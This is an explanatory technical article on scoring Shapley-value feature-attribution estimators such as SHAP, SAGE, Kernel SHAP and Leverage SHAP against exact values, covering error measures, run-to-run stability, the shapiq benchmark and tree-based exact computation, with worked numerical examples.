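# Evaluating feature-attribution estimators against exact values: error, stability across runs and critical difference diagrams

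## What is estimated, and how an estimate is scored

Feature attribution explains a machine-learning model by dividing a number among the model's input features, such as a loan applicant's income. The number may be a single prediction, such as the applicant's estimated risk of default, or the model's performance over a whole dataset. Two popular methods, SHAP for single predictions and SAGE for performance, divide the number using a rule from cooperative game theory. Lloyd Shapley proposed the rule in the early 1950s for sharing a group's gains among its members.

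Computing exact attributions requires the model's output under every combination of present and absent features, and each additional feature doubles the number of combinations. Software therefore evaluates only some of them and returns an estimate. The estimate differs from the exact values, and two runs of the same program on the same prediction can return different estimates. To measure these errors, researchers use problems with few enough features, or enough structure, to calculate the exact values, and score the estimates against them.

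### The Shapley value

A coalition is a subset of the features that the model treats as known, with the rest absent. A value function, or game, is a rule $v$ that gives every coalition $S$ a number $v(S)$. Take a model with three features and one input to explain. Let $v(S)$ be the model's average prediction when only the features in $S$ are known, measured from its average prediction when none are:

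| Coalition | none | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1, 2 | 1, 3 | 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 0 | 6 | 3 | 0 | 12 | 6 | 6 | 15 |

The prediction lies 15 units above the average, and the task is to divide those 15 units. One way is to add the features one at a time and credit each with the rise it brings. In the order 2, 1, 3, feature 2 brings 3, feature 1 brings 12 − 3 = 9, and feature 3 brings 15 − 12 = 3. Other orders give other credits:

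| Order | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 6 | 9 | 0 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 9 | 3 | 3 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 9 | 3 | 3 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 6 | 9 | 0 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 9 | 6 | 0 |
| Average | 7.5 | 6 | 1.5 |

The last row holds the Shapley values, which are each feature's average contribution over all orders. For example, feature 3 adds nothing on its own, but it adds 3 whenever feature 2 is already present. Feature 2 comes before feature 3 in half of the orders, so feature 3's Shapley value is 1.5.

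Many orders put the same set of features ahead of a given feature, so the average over orders can run over coalitions instead. For feature $i$ among $d$ features,

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq D\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr],$$

where $D$ is the full set of features and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of $S$ precede $i$. For feature 1 the weights are 1/3 for the empty coalition, 1/6 for {2}, 1/6 for {3} and 1/3 for {2, 3}, and the sum is 2 + 1.5 + 1 + 3 = 7.5.

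Shapley's rule is the only one with all four properties listed in *Improving the Weighting Strategy in KernelSHAP* (Olsen and Jullum, 2024). The shares add up to the total. Features that always contribute equally get equal shares. A feature that never changes the value gets zero. If one game is a weighted sum of others, its Shapley values are the same weighted sum of theirs. This last property, linearity, explains a good deal about how sampling errors behave.

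The formula requires $v$ at all $2^d$ coalitions, which is 1,024 for ten features, just over a million for twenty and over a billion for thirty. Computing the values exactly is NP-hard in general, as Olsen and Jullum note, so nobody expects a fast method that works for every game. Linear models and decision trees have enough structure to allow shortcuts. For most other models, one can either enumerate all coalitions of a few features or use sampling.

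### The value functions of SHAP and SAGE

A trained model usually needs a number in every input field, so it has no output for "features 1 and 2 only" until someone chooses what to substitute for feature 3. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) treats this choice as separate from the choice of estimator, a distinction that is essential for interpreting any benchmark.

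The simplest choice is a baseline: fill the absent features from one fixed row $b$, so that $v(S)=f(x_S,b_{\bar S})$, where $x$ is the input to explain and $\bar S$ the set of absent features. Any single row is somewhat arbitrary, so most software averages over many rows, the background data. This gives the marginal value function,

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\bigr],$$

with the absent features drawn from the data without regard to the values of the known ones. The conditional value function draws them only from cases that agree with the known values:

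$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\bigr].$$

Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* and defined it as the Shapley values of the conditional version. To compute these values, they assumed that the features are independent and replaced the conditional average with the marginal one. The two averages are equal under independence, but otherwise they and their Shapley values generally differ.

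A small example from Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, shows how much the marginal and conditional versions can differ. Two binary features are always equal, each being 0 half of the time, and the model returns the first one. For the input (1, 1), the prediction is 1 and the average prediction is 1/2, which leaves 1/2 to divide between the features. Under the marginal version, fixing feature 2 at 1 and drawing feature 1 at random leaves the average at 1/2, so feature 1 receives the full 1/2 and feature 2 receives nothing. Under the conditional version, feature 2 being 1 implies that feature 1 is also 1, so the expected prediction rises to 1 and each feature receives 1/4, even though the model never reads feature 2.

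Janzing and colleagues conclude that the marginal version is correct, because explaining a model means asking what happens when somebody changes its inputs, regardless of how those inputs are related in the outside world. Critics object that marginal sampling feeds the model impossible data. In this example, half of the draws pair a 1 for feature 2 with a 0 for feature 1, which never occurs. Olsen and Jullum think the conditional version is preferable in many situations, and suspect that most software uses the marginal one because it takes less computation. Chen and colleagues accept both for different purposes, with marginal values describing how the model's formula uses its inputs and conditional values describing which features carry information about its output. That seems the most sensible reading, since neither calculation in the two-feature example contains an error.

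For a benchmark the consequence is blunt. A flawless marginal estimator, scored against conditional values in the two-feature case, would miss each feature by 0.25, and no amount of sampling would shrink the gap. Such mismatches arise in ordinary software. A paper on sampling orders in pairs, *Shapley Values* (2025), gives this as a main reason why TreeSHAP, an algorithm for tree models, can disagree with SHAP's general-purpose estimators: TreeSHAP follows a conditional definition and the others typically a marginal one. (TreeSHAP also has a marginal variant, so a study that takes its exact values from trees has to say which it used.)

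SAGE (Shapley additive global importance) replaces the prediction with the model's performance. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, define its value function as

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell(f_\varnothing,Y)\bigr]-\mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell(f_S(X_S),Y)\bigr].$$

Here $Y$ is the true outcome, $\ell$ is a loss that grows as predictions get worse, $f_S$ is the model with the features outside $S$ averaged out, and $f_\varnothing$ is the model's mean prediction. The value of a coalition is the amount by which knowing its features lowers the expected loss. SHAP gives each feature a value for every input, while SAGE gives each feature a single value for the whole dataset. By linearity, a feature's SAGE value is the average, over the data, of its SHAP values for the loss. The three-feature table also works as an example for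 SAGE if the value 12 for the coalition {1, 2} means that those two features lower the loss by 12.

Covert and colleagues define SAGE conditionally but compute it with marginal sampling, and they state that this changes the cooperative game whose Shapley values are estimated. Two perfectly correlated features have equal SAGE values under the conditional definition but may have unequal ones under the marginal definition. A feature that the model ignores gets zero under the marginal definition but may get credit under the conditional one.

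Closeness to exact values shows that an estimator computes its target well, not that the target is a good explanation. In the two-feature case, an estimator that returned 1/4 and 1/4 would score perfectly against conditional values but would mislead a reader who wanted to know which input the program uses. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that no attribution method is free of assumptions and that a result means something only relative to them. Another survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), lists known problems with Shapley-based attributions, including sensitivity to correlated features and misleading importance under certain model structures. Better sampling does not fix these problems, because they are in the exact values themselves.

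### Two sources of sampling error

Once the value function is chosen, an estimator's error comes mainly from using only some of the coalitions and from computing each coalition's value on only some of the background data.

A single random order passes through four of the eight coalitions in the three-feature example. The order 2, 1, 3 gives the estimates (9, 3, 3), while the exact values are (7.5, 6, 1.5). The estimates from all six orders average to the exact values, so this estimator is unbiased, meaning it is right on average over many runs, though any one run can be wrong. According to *ShaplEIG* (2026), a paper on choosing coalitions, this holds generally for estimators that average over sampled coalitions. These estimators differ in how much their results vary between runs and in how much they can reuse each evaluation of $v$ across features.

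How orders are sampled makes a large difference. In the example, averaging any order with its reverse gives the exact answer. The order 1, 3, 2 yields (6, 9, 0), its reverse 2, 3, 1 yields (9, 3, 3), and their average is (7.5, 6, 1.5). *Shapley Values* proves that such paired sampling is exact whenever features interact at most two at a time, and the example has no three-way interaction. A benchmark built from games like this one would make paired estimators look better than they are on games with higher-order interactions.

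Background data cause error even when an estimator visits every coalition. Suppose the value 12 for features 1 and 2 is the average over two background rows, one giving 9 and the other 15, and that both rows give the listed value for every other coalition. A program that enumerates all eight coalitions but uses only the row giving 9 returns (7, 5.5, 2.5), which differs from the exact values by 0.5, 0.5 and 1. The other row alone gives (8, 6.5, 0.5), and by linearity the two results average to the exact values.

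When the rows are drawn at random, this error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of their number. Baniecki, Casalicchio and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient and Accurate Explanation Estimation with Distribution Compression*, give the example that a relative error of 10 percent takes 100 points and one of 1 percent takes 10,000. *An empirical study of the effect of background data size* (2022) found that larger backgrounds gave more consistent SHAP values and feature rankings, but it tested only one dataset and one deep-learning model.

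SAGE averages the loss over a set of labelled rows, the foreground data, which may also be a sample. It computes each loss from a prediction that is already an average over background rows, and noise in that average can shift the expected loss instead of cancelling out. Covert and colleagues' proof that their SAGE estimates converge therefore lets the number of background draws grow without limit, along with the number of sampled orders.

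Whether a limited background counts as error depends on the stated target. The result (7, 5.5, 2.5) is exact for the one-row background but wrong for the two-row one. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) points out that software that condenses the background into a few cluster centers computes Shapley values for a different distribution, so it may not be approximating the same values as software that samples rows.

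Studies handle the two sources of error by holding one fixed. In *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, Musco and Witter (2024) take the value function as given and analyze only the error from using some of its coalitions, although they also test what happens when the values are noisy. Chen and colleagues score their estimators on a single baseline row, which makes $v(S)$ exactly computable and leaves coalition sampling as the only source of error. Baniecki and colleagues instead vary the choice of background rows.

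The effects of background sampling and coalition sampling are hard to separate. Hwang and colleagues changed the random seed for the background while holding the trained model fixed, but setting the seed for coalition sampling in Kernel SHAP, the regression-based estimator in the SHAP software, had no effect in their set-up. They therefore do not attribute all the variation to the background. Their reference values use the full training data as background and at most 1,024 coalitions, which covers every coalition in the three datasets with 8 or 10 features. The fourth dataset, German Credit, has 16 features and 65,536 coalitions, so its reference values are estimates. Only Shapley values of a fixed value function computed without sampling are "exact values", while "reference values" are whatever values a study uses to score estimates, including estimates from a much longer run.

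A budget should also specify whether it counts coalitions or model evaluations. With 100 background rows, evaluating one coalition takes 100 model evaluations, so a budget of 1,000 coalitions requires 100,000 model evaluations. Two studies that both report "1,000 evaluations" may therefore differ a hundredfold in computation.

### Measures of error

The most direct score is the mean absolute error (MAE). Write $\hat\phi$ for an estimate and $\phi$ for the reference. SHAP produces $d$ numbers for each of $n$ inputs, so Baniecki and colleagues average over both:

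$$\text{MAE}_{\text{SHAP}}=\frac{1}{nd}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{d}\bigl|\hat\phi_j(x^{(i)})-\phi_j(x^{(i)})\bigr|.$$

SAGE produces only $d$ numbers in all, which leaves an average over features:

$$\text{MAE}_{\text{SAGE}}=\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d}\bigl|\hat\phi_j-\phi_j\bigr|.$$

In the three-feature example, the order 2, 1, 3 has errors of 1.5, 3 and 1.5, so its MAE is 2. The MAEs of the six orders, in table order, are 1, 2, 2, 2, 2 and 1. Their mean is 1.67, which is the MAE a user should expect on average from a single run. The six estimates average to the exact values, but their mean MAE is above zero because MAE removes the signs of the errors before averaging.

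Squared error sums $(\hat\phi_j-\phi_j)^2$ over the features, and mean squared error divides that sum by the number of features. Squaring gives large errors more weight than absolute error does. The estimate from the order 2, 1, 3 has twice the MAE of the estimate from 1, 2, 3 but three times the squared error (13.5 against 4.5), because its value for feature 2 is off by 3.

Relative squared error divides the squared error by the sum of the squared reference values:

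$$\frac{\sum_j(\hat\phi_j-\phi_j)^2}{\sum_j\phi_j^2}.$$

The denominator here is 7.5² + 6² + 1.5² = 94.5, so the relative squared error is 0.14 for the order 2, 1, 3 and 0.05 for 1, 2, 3. Dividing removes the units, so changing a model's output from dollars to cents multiplies the MAE by 100 and the squared error by 10,000 but leaves the relative squared error unchanged. SHAP errors are in units of the model's output and SAGE errors in units of its loss, so raw MAEs from different datasets cannot sensibly be averaged. When the reference values are all close to zero, though, even a small error gives a large relative error.

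None of these measures accounts for the ranking of the features, which is often what a reader takes away from an explanation. The estimates from the orders 1, 3, 2 and 2, 1, 3 both have an MAE of 2, but one is (6, 9, 0), which wrongly ranks feature 2 first, while the other is (9, 3, 3), which correctly ranks feature 1 first. Baniecki and colleagues therefore also report how many of the features with the largest exact values an estimate identifies.

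### Deviation over repeated runs

Suppose each run of the program draws one of the six orders at random. Over many runs, the estimate for feature 1 is 6 half of the time and 9 the other half, always 1.5 away from its mean, so its standard deviation is 1.5. The standard deviation is 2.45 for feature 2 and 1.5 for feature 3. These three numbers are the deviation of the attributions, which measures how much a feature's estimated value changes from run to run.

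A study may instead compute the MAE of each run and take the standard deviation of those MAEs. For the MAEs 1, 2, 2, 2, 2 and 1, this deviation of the error is 0.47. It can be small even when the explanation changes a lot between runs. For example, if a program draws only from the four orders with an MAE of 2, the deviation of the error is zero. But its output still varies between (6, 9, 0) and (9, 3, 3), and the three attributions have standard deviations of 1.5, 3 and 1.5.

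Stable attributions do guarantee a stable error, because the triangle inequality limits the difference in MAE between two runs to the average absolute change in their attributions. The error can still be large, however. A program that always used the order 1, 3, 2 would have zero deviation of both kinds and an MAE of 2 on every run. Repeating the runs would not reveal this bias without reference values.

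Papers use "stability" for both deviations. Baniecki and colleagues rank methods for stability by the standard deviation of the MAE over repeats. Hwang and colleagues compare the attributions of one run directly with those of another, which requires no reference values. A reader who wants to know whether a repeat run will produce the same important features needs the second comparison.

A "±" in a results table can also mean either the standard deviation or the standard error. The standard deviation measures how much single runs vary. The standard error measures how precisely the mean has been estimated, and equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs. After 36 runs of the one-order program, the standard deviation of the MAE would still be about 0.47 and the standard error of its mean about 0.08. After 3,600 runs the standard error would be 0.008, but single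 runs would vary as much as before. Baniecki and colleagues repeat their downsampling experiments 33 times and report some results with standard errors and others with standard deviations. With 33 repeats, a standard deviation bar is 5.7 times as long as a standard error bar for the same results.

A practical estimator averages many orders in a single run. If it draws 100 orders independently, the standard deviations of the attributions fall by a factor of 10, to 0.15, 0.245 and 0.15. These figures are both the standard errors of the averages within a run and the standard deviations of the results across runs. Covert and colleagues' SAGE software estimates the standard errors as it samples and uses them to compute confidence intervals. These intervals cover the variation from the sampling that the program repeats during the run. If the background is a fixed set of rows, they leave out the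 error from the choice of those rows.

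## shapiq: exact values from every combination of features

The most direct way to obtain exact values is to evaluate every coalition once and save the results. *shapiq* (Muschalik, Baniecki and colleagues, 2024) did this for more than 2,000 games and released them with a Python package of the same name, so other researchers can test estimators against the same values. The units that share a game's total are called players. They are features in SHAP and SAGE, but in some of these games they are training examples or small models.

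### Enumerating and storing a game

For each game with $n \le 16$ players, Muschalik and colleagues computed $v(S)$ for all $2^n$ coalitions (65,536 for 16 players) and saved the results to a file. Shapley's formula then gives the exact values from these results, and an estimator under test looks up $v(S)$ in the file instead of running a model.

How much computation the stored values save depends on the application. In local explanation, the benchmark's name for SHAP's task, evaluating a coalition means running a trained model with some inputs replaced. In data valuation, the players are training examples, and $v(S)$ is the test performance of a model trained only on $S$. A game with 15 training examples therefore requires almost 33,000 training runs, and the benchmark has ten versions of each such game. Without the stored values, testing a new estimator would mean repeating the training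 runs for every coalition it uses. Computing the stored games took about 240 CPU hours, and running the estimators took about 1,920 more.

The files also make comparisons repeatable, because every estimator and every later rerun uses the same stored value for a given coalition. The stored values fix the background rows too, so only coalition sampling can cause error.

Enumeration does not correct mistakes in $v$ itself, however. The changelog on *shapiq*'s page on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, includes an October 2026 fix to the code that fills in absent features. That code had averaged the baseline prediction over the whole dataset but predictions for the other coalitions over a subsample. If $v(\varnothing)$ comes from such a baseline and is too high by $\delta$, every Shapley value is too low by $\delta/d$, because the empty coalition has weight $1/d$ in the formula. With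 14 features and a baseline 0.7 too high, each attribution would be 0.05 too low, and no comparison against the enumerated values would reveal the error.

Enumeration is also practical only for small games. At one millisecond per coalition, it takes about a minute for 16 players, nine hours for 25, twelve days for 30 and about 4 × 10¹⁹ years for 100. Above 16 players, Muschalik and colleagues therefore use games whose structure lets them compute the exact values without enumeration.

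Most of these are synthetic, and the three-feature game from earlier shows how they work. Its values are sums of Möbius interactions, where a coalition's Möbius interaction is what it adds beyond its smaller subsets. Feature 1 alone adds 6 and feature 2 alone adds 3. The pair {1, 2} is worth 12, which is 3 more than its members separately, and the pair {2, 3} also adds 3. All other interactions are zero. The Shapley value splits each interaction equally among its members, so feature 1 gets 6 + 1.5 = 7.5, feature 2 gets 3 + 1.5 + 1.5 = 6 and feature 3 gets 1.5, as before.

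A synthetic game reverses this process. The program draws 30 or 150 coalitions at random and gives each a random weight between −1 and 1. The value of $S$ is the sum of the weights of all drawn coalitions that $S$ contains. Even with 50 players, computing the exact Shapley values takes only one division per drawn coalition. The remaining large games use decision trees and random forests with 30 features, and a specialized algorithm computes their values.

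### What the benchmark contains

The benchmark covers 11 machine-learning applications as well as the synthetic games. The applications include local explanation, data valuation, global explanation (SAGE's task), uncertainty explanation, feature selection, and the valuation of whole datasets. Muschalik and colleagues count 100 benchmark games, each a combination of application, dataset, model and settings. Most games have several instances, such as 30 different predictions to explain. The 84 games with at most 16 players have 2,042 instances in total, which matches the paper's count of precomputed configurations.

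Three tabular datasets supply 76 of the 100 games: Adult Census with 14 features, Bike Sharing with 12 and California Housing with 8. Another 20 games are synthetic, three use images and one uses text. An estimator that happens to suit the California Housing data could benefit in up to 26 games, so a tally over all 100 should not be read as 100 independent tests.

The package had 14 estimators in 2024, and the paper sorts the main ones into three families:

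- Kernel-based estimators, such as Kernel SHAP, fit a weighted linear regression to the values of the sampled coalitions and use its coefficients as the estimates. Fitted to all coalitions, the regression returns the exact Shapley values.
- Stratified estimators, such as SVARM, group the sampled coalitions by size and estimate an average value for each group.
- Mean-estimation methods average sampled contributions directly. The simplest is permutation sampling, the averaging over random orders described earlier.

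Muschalik and colleagues ran the estimators over a wide range of budgets, counted in coalitions, and their error curves extend to 100 percent of the coalitions. They scored the estimates by mean squared error (MSE), MAE and Precision@5.

### How Precision@5 and MAE can disagree

Precision@5 is the share of the five most important players, by absolute exact value, that also appear among the estimate's top five. It ignores both the order within the five and the size of the errors. In the following example, two estimates of the same six attributions get opposite verdicts from the two measures:

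| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | MAE | Precision@5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact values | 10 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2.2 | 2.0 | | |
| Estimate A | 10 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 0.07 | 0.8 |
| Estimate B | 7 | 11 | 3 | 7 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 2.00 | 1.0 |

Estimate A is almost perfect, but it swaps two nearly equal features at the edge of the top five, which lowers its Precision@5 from 1 to 0.8. Estimate B has 30 times the MAE and puts the wrong feature first, yet its Precision@5 is perfect. B is better for someone who only wants a shortlist of features to investigate, but A is better for almost any other purpose.

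A high Precision@5 is also easier to achieve with fewer features. Choosing five features at random gives an expected score of 5/8, or 0.63, on California Housing, 0.36 on Adult Census and 0.05 in a problem with 100 features. A score of 0.6 is therefore no better than guessing on California Housing, but quite good in the 100-feature problem.

### The best estimator depends on the application

The benchmark's main result is that no estimator is best on every task. Kernel-based estimators did best on local explanation, uncertainty explanation and unsupervised feature importance, which divides up the information that features share. Stratified estimators did best on data valuation, dataset valuation and ensemble selection, where the players are small models that vote together. Mean-estimation methods were in between. The paper's summary counts how often each estimator came first, so it does not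 show the margins and, unlike an average rank, does not reflect consistent second places.

Muschalik and colleagues explain the pattern by coalition size and interaction order. A model trained on more data usually performs better, so in data valuation a coalition's size largely determines its value, and grouping coalitions by size removes much of the variation. In local explanation, a prediction can jump when one particular feature becomes known, whatever the size of the coalition. Interaction order matters because kernel-based estimators lose accuracy when interactions among many players dominate, and the Möbius interactions in the paper's examples are of higher order for data valuation than for local explanation.

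A small game shows why both explanations are plausible and that they overlap. Suppose four training sets are interchangeable and a model reaches an accuracy of 60, 80, 90 or 94 percent when trained on one, two, three or four of them. With no data, the value is 0. By symmetry, each set has a Shapley value of 94/4 = 23.5.

A stratified estimator uses the formula

$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{s=0}^{n-1}\bigl[\bar v_i^{+}(s)-\bar v_i^{-}(s)\bigr],$$

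where $\bar v_i^{-}(s)$ is the average value of the coalitions of size $s$ without player $i$, and $\bar v_i^{+}(s)$ is their average value after $i$ joins. All coalitions of the same size have the same value here, so one sample per group is enough. The estimate is (60 + 20 + 10 + 4)/4 = 23.5, with no error.

A kernel-based estimator has to fit a linear function to this curve. With 23.5 per player, the function is too low by 36.5 for single sets, 33 for pairs and 19.5 for triples. These errors cancel out over all coalitions but generally not over a sample, so players that happen to appear more often in the small coalitions get too much credit.

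The same game has strong high-order interactions. The Möbius interaction is 60 for each single set, −40 for each pair, 30 for each triple and −26 for all four. Diminishing returns to data alone can produce these interactions, so the "size" and "order" explanations partly describe the same curve.

*PolySHAP* (2026) later supported the part about interaction order. It proves that Kernel SHAP with paired sampling, which evaluates each sampled coalition together with its complement, returns the same estimates as a regression that also includes all pairwise interactions. Given enough coalitions, paired Kernel SHAP therefore errs only when three or more players interact. The same is true of the paired orders described earlier.

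The benchmark's measurements fit this account only loosely. Muschalik and colleagues tested how well a game can be rebuilt from its Shapley values alone. They used a weighted R², where 1 is a perfect fit and a negative score means a worse fit than a constant. Local explanation of images scored 0.66. On California Housing, local explanation scored 0.36, dataset valuation −0.08 and global explanation −1.62. The first three scores match the account, but global explanation had the worst fit of the four and the paper does not list it among the applications where stratified estimators lead. A poor fit from Shapley values alone is evidently not enough to predict which estimator does best. The synthetic games allow a cleaner test because they vary the largest interaction size while keeping the number of players fixed.

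### From 16 features to 100

Someone choosing an estimator for a model with 100 features would like to rely on results from 16. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, tested 11 estimators on problems with 14 to 101 players, with a budget of about 100 coalitions per player. These are the mean squared errors for SVARM, permutation sampling and Leverage SHAP, a newer version of Kernel SHAP with a different sampling scheme:

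| Problem | Players | SVARM | Permutation sampling | Leverage SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 14 | 0.00037 | 0.00062 | 0.000077 |
| Estate | 15 | 0.033 | 0.0053 | 0.00034 |
| ViT16 | 16 | 0.000057 | 0.00012 | 0.000035 |
| Cancer | 30 | 0.0035 | 0.00011 | 0.000032 |
| IL60 | 60 | 0.0022 | 0.00013 | 0.000026 |
| CG60 | 60 | 0.00097 | 0.00014 | 0.000025 |
| NHANES | 79 | 0.040 | 0.0035 | 0.00062 |
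| Crime | 101 | 15 | 2.7 | 0.75 |

Errors are comparable only within a row. SVARM has a lower error than permutation sampling with 14 and 16 players, but 5 to 32 times its error in every problem with 30 or more. The type of game may matter more than the number of players, because SVARM also has a much higher error with 15 players, and the two problems where it does better involve a language model and an image model. Leverage SHAP has a lower error than permutation sampling in all eight problems, by factors of roughly 3 to 16, so that ordering seems to carry over from small problems to large ones.

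One good reason to expect some rankings to change is coverage. With 16 players and 1,600 coalitions, an estimator can evaluate every coalition of up to three players, and every coalition missing at most three, and still have about 200 evaluations left. With 100 players and 10,000 coalitions, it cannot evaluate all 10,100 coalitions that contain only one or two players or are missing only one or two. A method that works by exhausting the smallest and largest coalitions can therefore get much further with 16 players than with 100. The right-hand side of shapiq's error curves, where the budget covers at least half of all coalitions, has no practical counterpart at 100 players.

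Another reason is the number of coefficients to fit. A regression with all interactions of up to three players has 697 for 16 players and 166,751 for 100. This regression had the lowest error of the 11 estimators on Estate, but Fumagalli and colleagues report no result for it with 60 or more players.

Computing time also matters, but stored games don't reflect it because looking up a value is almost instant. The adaptive estimator ShaplEIG uses the values already seen to choose each coalition. Part of its calculation grows with the fourth power of the number of players, so that part takes about 1,500 times as long with 100 players as with 16. In *ShapleyOG*, Rundel, Witter and colleagues (2026) cut the total overhead by a factor of up to 1,634 and compared estimators at equal total computing time. On average, their method beat non-adaptive competitors when each evaluation took at least a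 tenth of a second and a few thousand evaluations were enough. When evaluations are faster, an estimator that is more accurate for the same number of coalitions may still be less accurate for the same computing time.

The effect of the number of players also depends on what is being estimated. In *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) fit a simple model to the sampled coalitions, compute that model's values exactly, and then correct for its errors by sampling. The correction reliably helped with Shapley values. For interactions between players, they recommend it mainly below 30 players, because it can make the estimates worse in larger games. Their bound on the correction's variance grows with the logarithm of the number of players for Shapley values, in proportion to the number of players for pairwise interactions, and with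 its square for three-way interactions. At a fixed budget, going from 16 to 100 players multiplies these bounds by about 1.7, 6 and 39, respectively.

Testing this directly is hard because exact values for large games are available only when the games have a convenient structure. Thies and colleagues enumerate all feature combinations in games of up to 25 players and rely on tree models, graph models or synthetic games beyond that. Comparing 16 players with 100 therefore usually changes the type of game as well as its size. They acknowledge that explaining tree models may favor estimators that fit trees, so they also include other kinds of models.

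A test on 16 features still exposes faults well. An estimator that misses the exact values even after using all 65,536 coalitions has a bias or a bug that adding features will not fix. Small games also show how an estimator responds to interactions or coalition size. But ranking estimators at 100 features requires tests on problems of about that size, with a feasible budget.

### Changes to the package in 2025 and 2026

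The package has changed considerably since the 2024 paper. According to PyPI, version 1.4 (October 2025) began separating the games and the benchmark from the core software. Version 1.5 (May 2026) added the standard SHAP datasets and those of TabArena, a collection of tabular problems, to what had been only three tables. Version 1.6 (July 2026) added a framework for running benchmarks.

These releases and the two that followed also added ProxySHAP, RegressionMSR, OddSHAP, ShaplEIG, Leverage SHAP and PolySHAP, none of which were in the 2024 comparison. The finding that kernel-based estimators lead on local explanation therefore applies to the estimators compared in 2024. In tests by Fumagalli and colleagues, their own OddSHAP had a lower error than Leverage SHAP on all eight problems, and RegressionMSR had a lower error than Leverage SHAP on six. Leverage SHAP is the current package's recommended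 direct replacement for Kernel SHAP.

Version 1.8 (October 2026) replaced about 130 dataset-specific game classes with general ones. The package now downloads datasets when first needed instead of including data files, and it computes the exact values with its own algorithms. This makes new games easier to add, but a rebuilt game can change with the version of the dataset, the model library or the code that fills in absent features, as the October fix shows. Anyone reproducing the 2024 results should use the stored files from the original release.

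shapiq's algorithms for computing values from tree structure have also needed fixing. The older ones became numerically unstable at around 28 different features on a single decision path, and version 1.7 (August 2026) replaced them as the default. The 30-feature tree games of 2024 would be affected only if their trees had paths with about that many different features.

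## Leverage SHAP: exact values from tree models

The structure of decision trees makes it possible to compute exact Shapley values for a model with 100 features, which is too many for enumeration. Musco and Witter used tree models to test Leverage SHAP, their modified version of Kernel SHAP, on datasets with 4 to 101 features. Later studies have tested estimators the same way, often on the same datasets.

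### Why trees allow exact values

A decision tree applies yes-or-no tests on single features to an input until it reaches a leaf, which holds the prediction. The tree's output is therefore a sum over leaves in which all terms but one are zero. Because Shapley values are linear, the tree's Shapley values are sums of those of many small games, one per leaf, each involving only the features on the path to that leaf.

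Take the baseline value function, with an input $x$ and one background row $b$. Under coalition $S$, the tree reaches a leaf only if every test on its path succeeds, using $x$ for the features in $S$ and $b$ for the rest. A feature that passes with either row makes no difference, and a feature that fails with both rules the leaf out. Suppose that, of the other features on the path, $p$ pass only with $x$ and $q$ pass only with $b$. The leaf's value $\nu$ then counts exactly when all $p$ features are present and all $q$ are absent, so

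$$\phi_i=\nu\,\frac{(p-1)!\,q!}{(p+q)!}\quad\text{or}\quad \phi_i=-\nu\,\frac{p!\,(q-1)!}{(p+q)!},$$

depending on whether feature $i$ has to be present or absent. Each fraction is the share of orders in which adding feature $i$ switches the leaf on or off. For example, if a leaf worth 12 requires features 1 and 2 to be present and feature 3 to be absent, the three features get 2, 2 and −4.

These formulas do not include the total number of features. Musco and Witter's models have 100 trees with at most four tests on any path, so each model has at most 1,600 leaves. With 101 features, computing the exact values therefore takes at most 1,600 small calculations per background row, instead of evaluating about 2.5 × 10³⁰ coalitions.

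The TreeSHAP family of algorithms computes this sum efficiently. Its path-dependent variant uses no background rows. When a tree splits on an absent feature, this variant averages over both branches, weighting each by the share of training data that followed it. *QuadraSHAP* (Mohammadi, Reznikov and colleagues, 2026) expresses each leaf's game under this variant as a product with one factor per feature. The game's Shapley values are then integrals of polynomials, and for a path with four different features, each polynomial needs to be evaluated at only two points. Some other tree algorithms recover the polynomial's coefficients instead, which can greatly amplify rounding errors on long paths. The accuracy of "exact" values from trees therefore still depends on the accuracy of the arithmetic.

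### Kernel SHAP as a regression

Kernel SHAP approximates the game by a function that simply adds up one number $\beta_i$ for each feature present. It chooses the numbers to minimize

$$\sum_{0<|S|<d} w(|S|)\Bigl(v(S)-v(\varnothing)-\sum_{i\in S}\beta_i\Bigr)^2,\qquad w(s)=\frac{1}{\binom{d}{s}\,s\,(d-s)},$$

subject to the $\beta_i$ adding up to $v(D)-v(\varnothing)$. With every coalition included, the solution is the exact Shapley values, even when the fit is poor. In the three-feature example, the exact values (7.5, 6, 1.5) are the best fit, although they put the single features at 7.5, 6 and 1.5 when the game has 6, 3 and 0.

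In practice, Kernel SHAP samples coalitions with probabilities proportional to $w$ and fits only those. In the example, if it samples {1}, {2}, {3} and {1, 2}, the estimate is (7.8, 4.8, 2.4), with an MAE of 0.8.

Paired sampling adds the complement of every sampled coalition. If the pairs {1}, {2, 3} and {2}, {1, 3} replace the four coalitions above, the estimate becomes exact. The coalitions {1} and {2, 3} both have the value 6, which gives estimates for feature 1 of 6 directly and 15 − 6 = 9 by subtraction. The least-squares estimate is the midpoint, 7.5. The other pair gives 3 and 9 for feature 2, with a midpoint of 6, and feature 3 gets the remaining 1.5.

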